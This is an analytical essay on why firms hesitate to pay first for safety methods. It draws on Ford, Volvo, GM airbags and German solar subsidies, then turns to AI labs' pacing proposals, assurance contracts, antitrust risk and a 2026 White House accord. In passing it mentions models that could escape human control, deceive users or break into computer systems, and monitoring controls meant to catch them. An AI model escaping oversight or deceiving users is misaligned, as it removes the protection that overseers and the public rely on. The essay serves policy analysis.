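Companies do run expensive first trials when they expect to keep enough of the benefit. In the original example, a firm with a 30% chance of success would go ahead if it could collect a little over 3.3 from its rival whenever the method worked, which a patent could make possible.

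Patents are a poor fit for safety methods. US courts have made it hard to patent abstract ideas carried out on a computer, and licence fees discourage rivals from using a method, although everyone wants their systems to be safer. Patents also don't reward failed trials, even though these can save other firms the cost of repeating them.

Secrecy is easier to arrange. If the chance of success is 50% and each firm keeps its results to itself, both will run the trial and each can expect a payoff of 1, which is no more than they expected from the waiting game. But somebody is now certain to test the method, up from a 36% chance before, so outsiders who would benefit from safer AI may be better off.

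A lead over competitors is a stronger reward, and it can make firms race instead of wait. Suppose again that the chance of success is 30%, and that a firm with sole use of the method also takes business worth 4 from its rival. A firm that tries alone expects to gain 0.3 × 14 − 4, or 0.2. The other firm would then lose 1.2 on average if it did nothing but only 1 if it ran its own trial, so it runs one. Both firms then expect to lose 1, although neither would have lost anything if both had stayed out.

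AI companies often compete to go first instead of waiting for one another. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and kept the details of the method secret. About four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model and explained how it had been trained. OpenAI had little reason to expect a long monopoly, but even a few months' head start can be worth a lot when a method makes a better product. Waiting is therefore more likely to be a problem for methods that make AI safer without making it more useful.

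Whoever goes first can also gain experience, a good reputation and influence over later standards. These advantages don't always last, and many early makers of cars and solar panels lost them.

Finally, a developer may want its rivals to copy a safety method, because an accident at any lab could hurt them all. If a rival's use of the method is worth 3.5 to the pioneer, the pioneer can expect 0.3 × 13.5 − 4, or 0.05, and no longer needs a patent or a secret to gain from trying. But the rival can make the same calculation, and it would expect 4.05 if it let the other firm go first. In the equilibrium where both firms use the same strategy, each tries the method with a probability of only about 1%.

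## What happened to those who went first in other industries?

Car makers and the German government have paid for first trials that others could learn from. Some lost less than popular accounts suggest, and a few seem to have gained overall.

### Ford's safety campaign

Ford's 1956 cars came standard with stronger door latches and a steering wheel that gave way in a crash, and buyers could pay extra for seat belts and a padded dashboard. No car maker had made safety a major selling point before, according to *Seat Belts*, a history written for the US road safety agency (Ronan, 1979). Ford raised its advertising budget by 30% to $21.8m and set aside a third of that for safety.

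Ford also paid for research that its rivals could use. From 1955 to 1957, Ford and Chrysler gave $600,000 to a Cornell University study of crash injuries, half of the study's budget. General Motors (GM), the largest car maker, refused to contribute.

Ford's 1956 safety campaign became famous as a failure. The Henry Ford museum's page *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"* recounts that many people in the industry concluded that "safety doesn't sell". Ford's sales fell by 25.5% in 1956, but the whole industry's fell by 26.6%. Ronan's market share figures show no sign of a disaster.

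| Share of new US car registrations | 1954 | 1955 | 1956 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM | 50.7% | 50.8% | 50.8% |
| Ford | 30.9% | 27.6% | 28.4% |
| Chrysler | 12.9% | 16.8% | 15.5% |

Ford's share rose slightly, although GM had restyled its Chevrolets that year and Ford had hardly changed its cars. This doesn't prove that safety helped, because nobody knows how Ford would have done with ordinary advertising. Buyers did want some of the features. By Ford's count, 45% ordered the padding and one in seven ordered belts, though Ronan also gives 11.2% for belts.

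Ford took safety out of its advertising within months. Its executives blamed poor sales, while the campaigner Ralph Nader and other critics blamed pressure from GM, which thought that talk of crashes put people off driving. Ronan relies heavily on those critics, and their account of private phone calls between executives is hard to check. Ford kept the safety features themselves for at least another year. *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety*, a page on the enthusiasts' site Mac's Motor City Garage, also rejects the common claim that Ford dropped them immediately.

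GM had said it would not offer belts, but it began offering them within weeks of Ford's launch. The competition over safety then faded. American car makers made front lap belts standard only from about the 1964 model year, under pressure from state laws. A federal law of 1966 led to a rule requiring belts in all new cars from 1968. Ronan counts the delay as ten years and estimates that it led to 200,000 deaths, which is right only if everyone would have worn a belt. Surveys in 19 American cities found that only 14% of drivers wore one in 1984, according to *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005), a history of the airbag. At that rate, the delay would have led to about 28,000 deaths.

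### Volvo's free seat belt

In 1959 Volvo began fitting its cars with a seat belt, designed by its engineer Nils Bohlin, that crossed both the chest and the hips. It later let every other car maker use the design for free, according to Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin*. In the popular version, Volvo gave up a fortune to save lives.

Volvo may have given up little by not charging for its design. Bohlin wasn't certain to get a patent, according to the Swedish Intellectual Property Office's *Life-saving invention*. Hugh DeHaven, who had started the Cornell research, and another American had already patented a different three-point belt in 1955. If Volvo had charged, rivals might have found a way around the patent or kept using simple lap belts. Volvo also gained a reputation for safety that still helps it sell cars.

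Drivers everywhere gained more from the seat belt than Volvo did. According to a Volvo study of 28,000 accidents that Bohlin presented in 1967, the belt cut the risk of injury or death by as much as 75%. The US regulator later estimated that belts reduce deaths among people in the front seats of cars by about 45%. This estimate is a better guide because it doesn't come from the company that sold the belt.

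A free design saved car makers only the licence fee. They still had to pay for the belts, and people still had to wear them. American regulators soon required lap and shoulder belts in the front seats. Germany made three-point belts compulsory on every seat only in 2004, according to the German patent office's page *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*.

### General Motors' airbags

GM had resisted seat belts, but it went first with airbags and sold them on some large cars from 1974 to 1976. In 1975 it told regulators that it had spent $60m on the system and lost $250 on each one. It had sold only 10,000 cars with airbags. That works out at about $6,250 per car, more than many new cars cost at the time. GM gave these figures while arguing against a rule that would have forced it to fit airbags or something similar, so it had a reason to make the costs look high.

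GM also argued that customers didn't want airbags. In its survey of 475 buyers of full-size Oldsmobiles, 11% had considered an airbag and 3% had bought one. But about a third had not heard of the option, and the oil crisis had hurt sales of large cars. Albaum concludes that neither GM nor the government made a serious effort to promote airbags. Albaum sat on the board of an insurance industry group that campaigned for them, but a separate study for the regulator, *A Retrospective Analysis of the General Motors Air Cushion Restraint System*, also found that sellers would first have to calm buyers' fears and doubts. The poor sales are therefore weak evidence of how well airbags would have sold with a serious effort.

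GM's expensive trial also didn't settle whether airbags saved lives. According to *Air Bag Update* (Smith, 1977), GM's airbag cars, including some in company fleets, had covered over 400 million miles, but that was still too few for statistically valid conclusions.

George Eads, a White House economist, suggested a bigger trial in 1975. The government would pay the extra cost of fitting airbags to 500,000 cars a year, so no company would lose money by going first. The regulator did not object to a large trial but refused to delay its rule for the results. The government and several car makers later agreed on a trial, but the companies used an escape clause to withdraw after a new administration proposed a compulsory rule. Fear of such a rule had made a voluntary trial harder to arrange.

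A 1984 rule finally ended the waiting by requiring car makers to protect people in the front seats automatically, with airbags or with belts that fastened themselves. Makers had to do this in 10% of their cars from September 1986 and in all of them from September 1989. The rule gave extra credit for using airbags, and a 1991 law made them compulsory.

In 1969 GM warned that an inflating airbag could throw back a small child with lethal force. Car makers still hadn't solved this problem when passenger airbags became common in the 1990s, and for several years those airbags killed more children than they saved. Makers then reduced the force of the bags, and safety campaigns told parents to put children in the back seat. Deaths caused by airbags fell from 53 in 1997 to 6 in 2002. Requiring every company to adopt a new safety system can also spread that system's faults across the industry.

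### When going first paid

Some of the companies that moved early on airbags later benefited. Ford offered them as an option on two 1986 models and had sold only 749 cars with them by February 1987. That May it temporarily cut the price of the option from $815 to $295. A year later Chrysler announced it would make driver airbags standard. Its chief executive, Lee Iacocca, had fought airbags in the 1970s as president of Ford.

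In March 1990 two Chryslers with airbags collided head-on in Virginia, and both drivers walked away. Chrysler built a television campaign around the crash. News reports of similar escapes also made people want airbags, and the share of new cars that had them rose from 27% in 1990 to nearly 100% in 1995.

GM and the Japanese makers, which had waited, could not catch up quickly because they had to redesign their cars and find airbag suppliers with spare capacity. In the 1994 model year, 44% of GM's car lines still lacked airbags for both driver and passenger, compared with 25% at Ford and Chrysler. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that this put GM at a competitive disadvantage. Albaum does not estimate how much extra profit Ford and Chrysler made.

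They also took less risk than GM had in 1974. Every maker now had to install some kind of automatic protection, and the self-fastening belts that Ford chose for many of its cars added $150 to the cost of each car. A maker that went first with airbags therefore paid only the difference in cost between an airbag and a self-fastening belt, which customers liked less. Albaum thinks airbags would probably have disappeared in the early 1980s without government support.

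Airbags could spread through the market without a mandate once people knew they worked. European drivers began to ask for them after reading about the American experience, although no European law required them. Side airbags spread in the same way in the United States and were in about a third of new vehicles by the end of 2002.

### Germany's solar subsidies

In 2000 Germany began to guarantee a fixed price for 20 years to anyone who fed solar electricity into the grid. Customers paid for this policy, called a feed-in tariff, through their electricity bills. A household that put panels on its roof in 2004 received about 57 cents per kilowatt-hour, while one that did so in 2014 received about 13 cents. If someone else had paid to bring the price down, Germany could have waited and bought solar electricity for less than a quarter of the early price.

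Economists at the German research institute RWI, who criticized the policy, estimated the net cost of panels installed between 2000 and 2010 at about €53bn. By 2014 the surcharge for all kinds of renewable energy was over 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, about a fifth of what households paid for electricity.

Panel prices fell by roughly 90% between 2008 and 2020, and buyers all over the world benefited. Germany's contribution is hard to measure. Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik estimated in 2018 that policies around the world to create demand for solar power caused about 60% of the fall in panel costs between 1980 and 2012. Germany had a little over 40% of the world's solar capacity at the end of 2010. Multiplying the two gives a crude guess that German demand caused about a quarter of the fall, but the figures cover different periods, and early buyers may have mattered more than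 their share of the market suggests.

Gerarden (2023), in *Demanding Innovation*, modelled competition among solar panel manufacturers and found that a subsidy in one country leads to more solar power in others. Manufacturers sell worldwide, so a bigger market in one country gives them a reason to develop better panels, which they then sell everywhere. This is the same kind of externality that leads labs to underfund safety research.

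China was the other main cause. The fall in costs coincided with China's rise as a producer, which its industrial policies helped bring about, according to *The Power of Industrial Policy* (Gentile, Hémous and Marullaz, 2025). ITIF's *The Impact of China's Production Surge on Innovation* (2020) argues that Chinese subsidies lowered panel prices but undermined promising alternative technologies. The effects of German and Chinese policy are hard to separate, because Chinese companies built many of their factories to supply Germany and its neighbours. The popular claim that German households paid for the world's cheap solar panels is therefore only partly right.

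German solar manufacturers lost their early lead. Q-Cells, once the world's largest maker of solar cells, filed for insolvency in 2012. As panels became cheaper, other governments had less reason to wait, and China introduced its own national feed-in tariff in 2011.

### How far the comparisons apply to AI

All of these inventions worked in the end. People tend to write less about pioneers whose ideas failed, so these cases probably make going first look safer than it is. They also give only limited support to Amodei's idea of a race to the top. GM copied Ford's belts quickly, but it took laws to put belts and airbags in every American car.

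Tens of thousands of Americans died in car accidents each year, so researchers could eventually measure how well seat belts and airbags worked, and survivors could tell reporters about them. A catastrophic AI accident may happen once or never, and if a safeguard prevents one, there may be no visible evidence that it did. Smaller incidents, like those that led OpenAI and Anthropic to pause some training in 2026, do attract attention, but a method that stops them may not stop a much more capable model from escaping human control.

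Cars also change slowly. In 1975 Ford said it would need 33 months to put airbags in one line of cars and 52 months to put them in all of them, so a car maker that moved first could stay ahead for years. But DeepSeek matched OpenAI's first reasoning model in about four months, so an AI company that wins customers with a safer product may not keep that advantage for long. Slow rules are also a bigger problem for AI, because developers can release dozens of models in the 20 years the US government took to get from its first airbag proposal to a rule that covered every new car.

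From 1966, a federal regulator could set standards for all car makers and crash-test their cars with dummies inside. AI developers have no equally accepted test of whether a model will deceive its users. Ford had no such regulator in 1956, so its position then was closer to that of AI developers than GM's was in 1974.

The most important difference between car safety and AI safety may be who gets hurt. Seat belts and airbags mainly protect people inside the car, so buyers have a selfish reason to pay for them. Much of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people who had never been customers. That makes AI safety more like solar power, where much of the benefit went to people in other countries and Germany had to spend tens of billions of euros before the market could take over. But solar panels eventually became cheap enough to sell without subsidies, and a safety method that makes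 a model slower or less capable may always need someone to pay for it.

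## Can rivals agree to move together, and does competition law let them?

Ford and Germany both moved first and then had to wait to see who would follow. If rivals move together, none of them has to take that risk. Economists have designed contracts that make this easier, but in the United States an agreement between competitors to slow down may be illegal.

### Promises that depend on other promises

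Suppose a safety project needs 3 units of funding from each of three labs and is worth 4 units to each if it goes ahead. A lab that pays when another refuses loses its 3 units. An assurance contract removes this risk because each lab signs a promise to pay, and the organiser returns the money if any lab refuses.

A lab that signs now gains 1 if the other two sign and loses nothing if they don't. But a lab that expects another to refuse has no reason to sign, so nobody signing is still an equilibrium. The economists Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman showed in *Provision of Public Goods* (1989) that a group can avoid this kind of failure when funding a shared project. If contributions are refunded when the project falls short of its target, players who avoid pointless strategies and allow for small mistakes by others will fund it whenever it is worth more to the group than it costs. Bagnoli and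 Lipman assumed that everyone knows what the project is worth to everyone else.

In *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts* (1998), the economist Alexander Tabarrok eliminated the bad equilibrium with a bonus. If the contract fails, each lab that signed gets its money back plus 0.5.

| What the other two labs do | Payoff from signing | Payoff from refusing |
|---|---|---|
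| Both sign | 1 | 0 |
| One or neither signs | 0.5 | 0 |

Signing is now better for each lab whatever the others do, so all three sign and the organiser never pays the bonus. Tabarrok's organiser is a business, which could charge each lab 3.4 instead of 3 and keep the extra 1.2 in total.

This works because the project needs every lab. If two contributions were enough, a lab that expected the other two to sign would get 4 by refusing and only 1 by signing. Two labs could then contribute while the third benefited without contributing. If all three used the same strategy, each would sign with a probability of 46%, and the contract would succeed only 44% of the time, compared with 35% without the bonus.

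Requiring every lab to sign stops free riding but gives each lab a veto. If the project were worth only 2 to one lab, that lab would refuse, and the organiser would owe the other two their bonuses.

Experiments support the basic idea. Bagnoli and Michael McKee found in 1991 that groups with a refund rule usually raised enough money. *Early Refund Bonuses Increase Successful Crowdfunding* (2021), by Timothy Cason, Tabarrok and Robertas Zubrickas, found that refund bonuses could raise the success rate by half or more. Paying the bonus only to early contributors worked about as well and cost less. But the experimenters held the money, so nobody could sign and then refuse to pay.

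An organiser can't hold a slowdown in the same way. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, each lab would still gain by breaking its promise after both had signed. Each lab could deposit a large sum that it would lose if it cheated, but someone would have to detect the cheating and keep the money. An assurance contract removes the fear of being the only one to sign, but the agreement would still need to be enforced.

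### Treaties without an enforcer

Countries face this problem with every treaty, since no world government can make them comply. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), Scott Barrett asked which treaties would survive without outside enforcement. He called a treaty self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

Suppose each of ten countries can cut pollution at a cost of 2.5, and each cut is worth 1 to every country. If all ten cut, each gains 7.5. But a treaty with three members is already self-enforcing:

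- Each member gains 0.5. If one left, the other two would lose by continuing, so they would stop and the country that left would get nothing.
- Each outsider gains 3. A fourth country would gain only 1.5 if it joined, so it stays out.

The treaty achieves less than a third of the possible gain. If a cut cost 9.5 instead, the treaty would be worthwhile only if all ten countries joined. All ten would join, but each would gain only 0.5. Barrett concluded that self-enforcing treaties attract many members mainly when cooperation adds little.

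The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, did much better. It took effect only after ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals. Members also had to stop buying the chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and later had to stop selling the chemicals to them. Every country in the United Nations eventually joined.

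Barrett gave much of the credit to the trade measures. In the example, suppose an outsider loses 0.6 for every member that stops trading with it, and members lose little from the ban. With three members, an outsider gets 1.2 by staying out and 1.5 by joining. Each new member makes joining more attractive, so all ten join. A ban by one or two countries would be too weak to start this process, which is why the threshold matters. If the treaty binds nobody until three countries have ratified it, the third gains by ratifying.

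Conditions for agreement on ozone were also unusually favourable. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting ozone-depleting chemicals would be worth over $1tn to the United States even if it acted alone, at a cost of about $21bn. Chemical companies expected to sell the substitutes. In 1990, members created a fund to help poorer countries with their costs.

The Kyoto Protocol on climate change also had a threshold, but it had no comparable trade measures. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew. A conditional promise may get an agreement started, but members must also be able to detect and penalize breaches.

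### What AI companies have promised

Each company that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 promised to publish a safety framework before a summit in Paris in February 2025, define the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level. Four more companies joined the original sixteen. By METR's count, 12 of the 20 had published a framework by March 2025. Those that hadn't included Mistral AI in France and Zhipu AI in China.

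Publishing a framework takes little effort, yet 40% of the signatories missed the deadline. Outsiders can't easily check whether a company keeps its promise to stop, because each company sets its own limits and usually runs its own tests. The promise also made no exception for cases where rivals went ahead, so a company that took it literally had to stop alone and accept whatever it lost by doing so.

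OpenAI's framework of April 2025 has such an exception. Before relaxing its requirements, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have changed, publicly admit the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to remain more protective than the rival. If every developer kept that last promise, none could be the first to lower its standards. But one developer without such a rule could lead the others to lower their standards almost to its level.

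Anthropic once had a similar clause. In February 2026 it went further and dropped its promise to stop training whenever its safeguards fell behind. *TIME* reported that the new policy called for a delay only if Anthropic's leaders believed both that the company was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

These clauses resemble the threat to race that sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But the clauses would not deter a developer that expects to win a race or doesn't believe the warnings.

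Anthropic came closest to offering an assurance contract in June 2026. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) recounts that the company wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It wanted several well-resourced labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. They would also need to agree on what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide. But nobody had designed the verification checks, and Anthropic did not give rivals an agreement to sign.

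*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement of July 2026, was a request to the US government and committed no company to anything. Its signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Another signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, said the statement would help establish common knowledge that AI companies may need to coordinate. Such common knowledge is useful if the companies are in a stag hunt. Schulman also hoped that labs would start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

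### The September endorsements

In Amodei's essay of September 2026, the plan for pacing had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives embedded evaluators continuing access, so that they can check its safety practices and promises. Anthropic committed to this alone and asked governments to require it of others.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
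3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis all endorsed the essay within nine hours. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, their calls for a slowdown were either an attempt to capture the regulators or an election stunt.

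Sacks's test is unfair if the companies are in a stag hunt, where a sincere company may still refuse to move alone. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin calls their position a kind of prisoner's dilemma, but describes companies that each want assurance that the other won't take advantage. If that assurance would be enough to get them to move, they are closer to a stag hunt. Martin also notes that AI shares fell that week, which may have given the companies another reason not to follow through.

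The endorsements didn't specify what anyone would have to do. Two months later, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what pacing meant or how to do it. Embedded evaluators could check whether a company keeps to a future limit, but they can't punish a company that breaks it. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties.

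### A limit that each lab measures for itself

OpenAI made a more specific proposal in November, when *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) suggested that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next fragment of text, with lower scores being better. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also published the company's own measurements, which he admitted would give competitors a clearer picture of its position.

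On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs adopt common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), their essay named no outside verifier or government overseer.

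Perplexity has two advantages as a limit. Developers already track it, and a single number is easier to compare with a threshold than a judgment about how dangerous a model is. But the labs' numbers aren't comparable yet, because OpenAI and Anthropic each test their models on their own private code. An outside evaluator could fix this by running every model on the same secret text.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's figures, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, before they use reinforcement learning to teach the model to solve problems and carry out tasks. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the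 same pretraining score, although o1 scores far higher on Anthropic's capability index. If labs capped only pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved about 52% as fast as the best models overall, with a plausible range of 35–75%. A cap would therefore roughly halve the speed of progress at best. It might do less, because developers would move money and staff to methods that the cap did not restrict. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading companies' private models.

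The table compares these promises and proposals with the Montreal Protocol.

| | Does it depend on others joining? | Can outsiders check it? | What does a breach cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Yes, until enough countries had ratified | Largely, through reports on production and trade | Possible loss of trade and other treaty benefits |
| Seoul commitments | No | Mainly whether a framework exists | Reputation |
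| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Partly, since it allows weaker safeguards if a rival goes ahead | Partly, since OpenAI must announce the change | Reputation |
| Anthropic's June offer | Yes | Not until someone designs the checks | Nothing specified |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | No | Yes | Reputation |
| Amodei's joint limits | Yes | Possibly, through evaluators | Nothing until a law or contract sets a penalty |
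| OpenAI's capability limits | Yes, labs would have to agree on them | Not on the labs' present private tests | Nothing specified |

None of the AI promises meets all three standards. They are weakest in the last column, and companies can't easily fix this themselves, because competition law is strictest about the kind of agreement that would work.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

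Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. But some agreements are illegal "per se", meaning the court doesn't consider the reasons for them. Agreements to limit output are usually illegal per se, and a pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

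Felstead compares several designs, based on a proposal by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities triggers a pause:

- If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is low because there is no agreement. The pause may also achieve little.
- If each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the labs have a better defence. But one lab's failed test would still stop another lab's work.
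- If the labs sign an agreement with each other, the risk is high, since a court could treat it as a plain limit on output.

A contract with a clear limit, inspections and fines would be the most likely to hold, but it would also give a prosecutor written proof of an agreement. A Tabarrok-style contract for a slowdown would have the same problem. A contract like the one in the worked example, where labs pay for a shared project, carries less legal risk. Under a 1984 law, courts must judge genuine joint research by the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government in advance do not risk triple damages.

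Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to count safety as a benefit. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court, arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected the defence because Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic where a catastrophe would hurt people outside the market, but a company's lawyers can't rely on that. A company that lost could have to pay customers three times their losses, and state prosecutors could sue even if the federal government approved.

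The first lawsuit came six days after Amodei's September essay. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, four subscribers to AI services accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of agreeing to improve their products more slowly. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint treats Amodei's essay as the offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptance, and that it has no leaked emails or secret witnesses.

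Amodei had written that some safety talks would need a narrow government waiver, and the plaintiffs say this shows that the companies knew the legal risk. Altman then said OpenAI wouldn't wait for an exemption, and its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs call these statements proof of intent.

*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to rivals slowing down together, which they say makes subscriptions less valuable, but not to a company slowing down on its own. The suit may well fail, because companies that say similar things in public haven't necessarily agreed to anything, and the September statements set no speed, date or penalty. But defendants have to pay their lawyers even if they win, and the case gives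 executives a reason to make vaguer statements in future.

### Legal ways to coordinate

Companies that want to coordinate have several options that don't require a new AI law. They can ask the Justice Department for a "business review letter", in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a plan, or ask the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for an advisory opinion. Both provide some reassurance, but customers and states can still sue. The two agencies could also publish general guidance for safety agreements. They withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and have since opened an inquiry into replacing them.

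Congress could grant an exemption. An earlier article in Lawfare suggests modelling it on the one that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. That would suit sharing news of incidents or dangerous behaviour, but an agreement to slow down would need a much broader exemption.

The government could also convene the talks. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, officials can sponsor a voluntary agreement between competitors for national defence, and companies that follow its terms gain a legal defence against antitrust claims. Officials have to supervise the meetings. FEMA, the federal emergency agency, used this power during the Covid-19 pandemic so that medical suppliers could coordinate. Nobody has tested whether the power would cover an agreement to produce less of something.

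Companies may also lobby together for a law that limits them all, since the Supreme Court has held that competition law generally doesn't apply to joint petitions to the government. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop at set thresholds, because a company that obeys a law isn't conspiring with its rivals.

The case for an antitrust exemption is that legal uncertainty discourages useful cooperation. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The administration's term, "moat-digging," implies that the companies want to keep out competitors. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has questioned the sincerity of companies that ask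 for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time. The two requests alone don't seem to justify this suspicion, because a company that wanted a common rule might ask for both in case one failed.

Opposition also comes from critics of big business. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (October 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposes a way to structure safety talks instead. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* agrees that existing law leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

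When the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a group of antitrust specialists in November for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), almost none wanted Congress to write an exemption, though most saw value in guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify agreements that harm competition.

In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American car makers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to make sure that none of them installed the equipment before the others. They settled without admitting it. A company that dislikes going first has reason to want an agreement that nobody will, even when going first would make people safer. An exemption from competition law that covered any talks about safety could therefore protect an agreement to delay safety measures.

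A narrower exemption would avoid much of this problem. It could cover limits on training or releasing models above a set level of capability, and expire after a year or two. It could also require an official to attend the talks and the terms to be published. It would not protect agreements on prices, customers or the adoption of safeguards. Companies could start with incident reports and shared tests, which carry less legal risk, but those would only make a slowdown easier to check. A binding agreement on speed still needs government approval, which the current government doesn't seem eager to give.

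### China as the outsider

Even a legal agreement between all the American developers would leave out their competitors in China. Amodei argues that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead and endanger national security. He therefore treats the lead as the limit on how much democratic countries can slow down.

How quickly they would reach that limit depends on whether China slows down too. Suppose Chinese developers are six months behind and American companies slow to 80% of full speed. If China continued at full speed, it would catch up in 30 months. But Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. If half of China's progress depended on American progress, its speed would fall to 90% and catching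 up would take 60 months. Nobody knows the actual share, but it is unlikely to be zero.

This is a reason to start with a domestic agreement, as Lifland and colleagues suggest, and try to extend the rules later. It also makes such an agreement less like Barrett's three-member treaty, in which outsiders lost nothing when the members made their cuts. The American companies would still take a risk, because a slowdown that began with a comfortable lead could become hard to sustain as the lead shrank.

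Amodei thinks the most feasible agreement with China is a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He thinks an agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself harder still. Barrett's theory predicts roughly this order, since countries readily promise not to do things they had little wish to do. Amodei compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but let each side keep its deterrent. But a training run inside a data centre is much harder to see than missile silos, which inspectors could count from satellites.

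The American and Chinese governments have made only a small start on working together. Amodei welcomed a White House plan for a hotline with China to report AI incidents in his November essay. But in early October, President Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), and announced the White House accord with American companies instead.

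Amodei wants to pursue talks while keeping controls on exports to China. Mowshowitz, who supports this approach, reports that Amodei backs three bills for restraining China, including one on chip security. Export controls may protect the American lead and so leave more time for pacing. But they give China no reason to agree to limits, because it would face the controls whether or not it limited its own AI. By contrast, a country could escape the Montreal Protocol's trade measures by joining the treaty. The United States could offer to relax some controls in return for limits it could verify, but if China then cheated, it would have more chips to race with.

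## Can common standards, audits, laws or taxes remove the cost of going first?

Competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree on a slowdown, but a government can impose one. A company that slows down under a common rule doesn't fall behind, because its competitors have to slow down too. The rule removes the gain from defecting only if someone notices breaches and the penalty outweighs the gain. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, a lab that refused to pay was better off by 1. If a regulator catches one breach in four, the fine has to be more than 4 to outweigh that gain.

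In Gan's model of three racing labs, a month's head start is worth about 2.5% of a lab's expected payoff. For a company worth $1tn, that is $25bn, so a regulator that caught half of all breaches would have to fine each offender more than $50bn to deter cheating. It may be easier to take the head start away, for instance by banning the company from using a model it trained in breach of the rules.

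Many of the common standards that governments and companies have adopted so far require safety work or outside checks but don't limit how fast a company can develop AI.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's preferred term for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that each company promised to set up:

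1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

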